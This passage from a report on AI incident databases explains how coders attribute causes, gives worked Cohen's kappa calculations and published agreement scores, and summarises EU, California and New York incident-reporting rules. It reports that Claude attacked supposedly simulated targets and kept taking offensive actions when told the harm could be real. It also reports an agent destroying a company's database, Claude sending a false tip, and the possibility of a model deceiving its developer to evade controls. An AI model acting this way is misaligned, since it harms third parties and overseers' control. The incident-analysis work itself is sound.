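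An experiment can test a proposed reason more directly. In the break-ins, Claude may plausibly have attacked because its instructions described the targets as simulated. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, then had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Being told the targets were simulated therefore wasn't the whole reason in that case, even if the model might have said it was when asked.

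This applies a but-for test to an agent's reasons. Developers can do this because they can rerun a model, which investigators can't do with a pilot. The result still depends on which words the developer changes, and one transcript can't show how other models would behave. Without such a test, a coder can record the agent's decision as "yes" and its reason as "unknown".

### How to measure agreement

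If two people code the same incident differently, at least one of the codes is unreliable. Researchers therefore often ask two coders to work independently on the same sample and measure how often they agree. Simple percentages can be misleading because coders sometimes agree by chance, so many studies use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

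A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether configuration contributed to each. Both answer yes for 40 and no for 40. They disagree on the other 20, and each coder answers yes for 10 of those, so each answers yes half the time overall. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 50, 25 with yes and 25 with no. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

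The second column of the next table shows what happens when the coders look for a rarer cause.

| | Common cause | Rare cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both answer no | 40 | 88 |
| They disagree | 20 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The coders agree more often about the rare cause, but nearly always by agreeing that it was absent. When at least one of them identifies the rare cause, they agree in only 2 of 12 cases. A database that reported "90 percent agreement" for this field would overstate how reliably its coders could identify the cause.

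### Published agreement scores

Wang and colleagues report the best results for agent incidents. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 failure modes and was 0.95 for the choice between low and high autonomy. Agreement was also high on the modes most relevant to configuration and agent decisions, with 0.89 for both boundary violation and overextension of delegated authority, and 0.85 for insufficient control. It was lowest for behaviour that drifts over time, which is hard to see in a short report.

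These scores show that coders can apply several labels to one incident and still agree. However, the two coders had developed the definitions together and would have discussed many borderline cases, so coders who had only the written definitions would probably agree less often.

Agreement scores are lower in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, where two coders classified a random sample of 150 incidents. Their alpha, a measure related to kappa, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Their kappa was 0.58 for flags marking the worst plausible outcome. The researchers describe the agreement on failure modes as "only moderate". It makes sense that coders would agree less about how a system failed than about the harm, though the difference in alpha is small.

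The Agent Incident Registry has no agreement score because, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, its records were not coded independently. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first curator's labels, and people who see an existing answer tend to accept it. The review could still catch mistakes, but nobody knows how often a second person working only from the sources would choose the same causal role.

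The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* states that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It describes an article on this as "forthcoming", and searches found no published validation identified as the tracker's. The claim is hard to interpret because it comes without figures. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.9, matching them is impressive, but if they reach 0.4, the classifier is as unreliable as they are. There are also no separate results for Entity and Intent, the fields that matter most for jointly caused harm.

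Studies of other classifiers suggest the claim is plausible. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a language model and two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents, with up to five labels per record. The researchers divided the number of labels two coders shared by the total number of different labels the pair used. For example, if one coder chose configuration and agent decision, and the other chose configuration and plain error, they would share one label of three and score 0.33. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other.

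The model agreed with each person more than the people agreed with each other. But these labels concerned responses such as fixes and apologies, which companies often announce. Identifying causes requires more inference. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also compared a model with people, on harms from self-driving vehicles and chatbots. It used only three to six pairs of human raters per topic and calls the comparison a "sanity-check". Neither study tested whether a model can tell which of several causes were necessary.

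### Agreement is not accuracy

Two coders who read the same incomplete article can make the same mistake. If no newspaper mentioned the hosting company's missing check, both would wrongly answer "no" for plain error in the shop owner's case, and their agreement would still be perfect. A language model that read the same articles would probably give the same wrong answer, which would raise its score against "expert consensus".

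*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives an example of how a rule can produce agreement. An engineer at Meta classified 20 AI failures without seeing the author's labels, and the two agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1.00. The author takes this as strong evidence that the categories are unambiguous. Yet the engineer had identified four of the 20 as structurally ambiguous. One was a slowdown of Amazon's Alexa assistant, which involved the software that served the model and possibly a gap in monitoring. Both coders chose the serving software because it was "the primary failure". In another, they chose a gap in the test data because it was "the named cause".

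The two coders shared a way of choosing one answer, so the score shows that they applied it consistently. It doesn't show that the second cause was absent or that the named cause was the true one. The sample was also small. Two coders who disagreed on one incident in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of agreeing on 20 in a row.

Testing coders' accuracy would require comparing their labels with a better source. Coders could label incidents from early news reports, label them again after an investigation with full logs, and count how often the assigned causes changed. The Claude incidents would be suitable, as would any case where a company and an outside investigator both examined the logs. None of the studies above made this comparison.

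### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could provide facts that newspapers can't obtain. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some companies to report serious events to a public authority. Sidhu and colleagues compared these laws in July 2026.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. A company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other cases. The European Commission's report template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and companies give definitive root causes in a final report. A company can describe several causes, though the singular "cause" in the second question may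 encourage it to name only one. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

A draft of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, commits companies to report the chain of events that led to a serious incident and an analysis of its root causes. At the time of that draft, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

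Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone many of the rules for such systems, so few reports may exist yet. Companies send the reports to national authorities, and the article doesn't require anyone to publish them.

California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days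 to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must briefly describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but it doesn't have to analyse the causes. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state is to publish only anonymised, combined information.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Its final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident instead of an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Companies will report to the state, so these reports won't automatically reach the public databases either.

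Most of the agent incidents described here would fall outside all three laws. Nobody died or was injured when PocketOS lost its database or when Claude sent the false tip, and neither event involved a model deceiving its developer in the way California's definition requires. Losing a company's data might count as serious harm to property under the EU's definition, but a general coding agent would not normally be a high-risk system.
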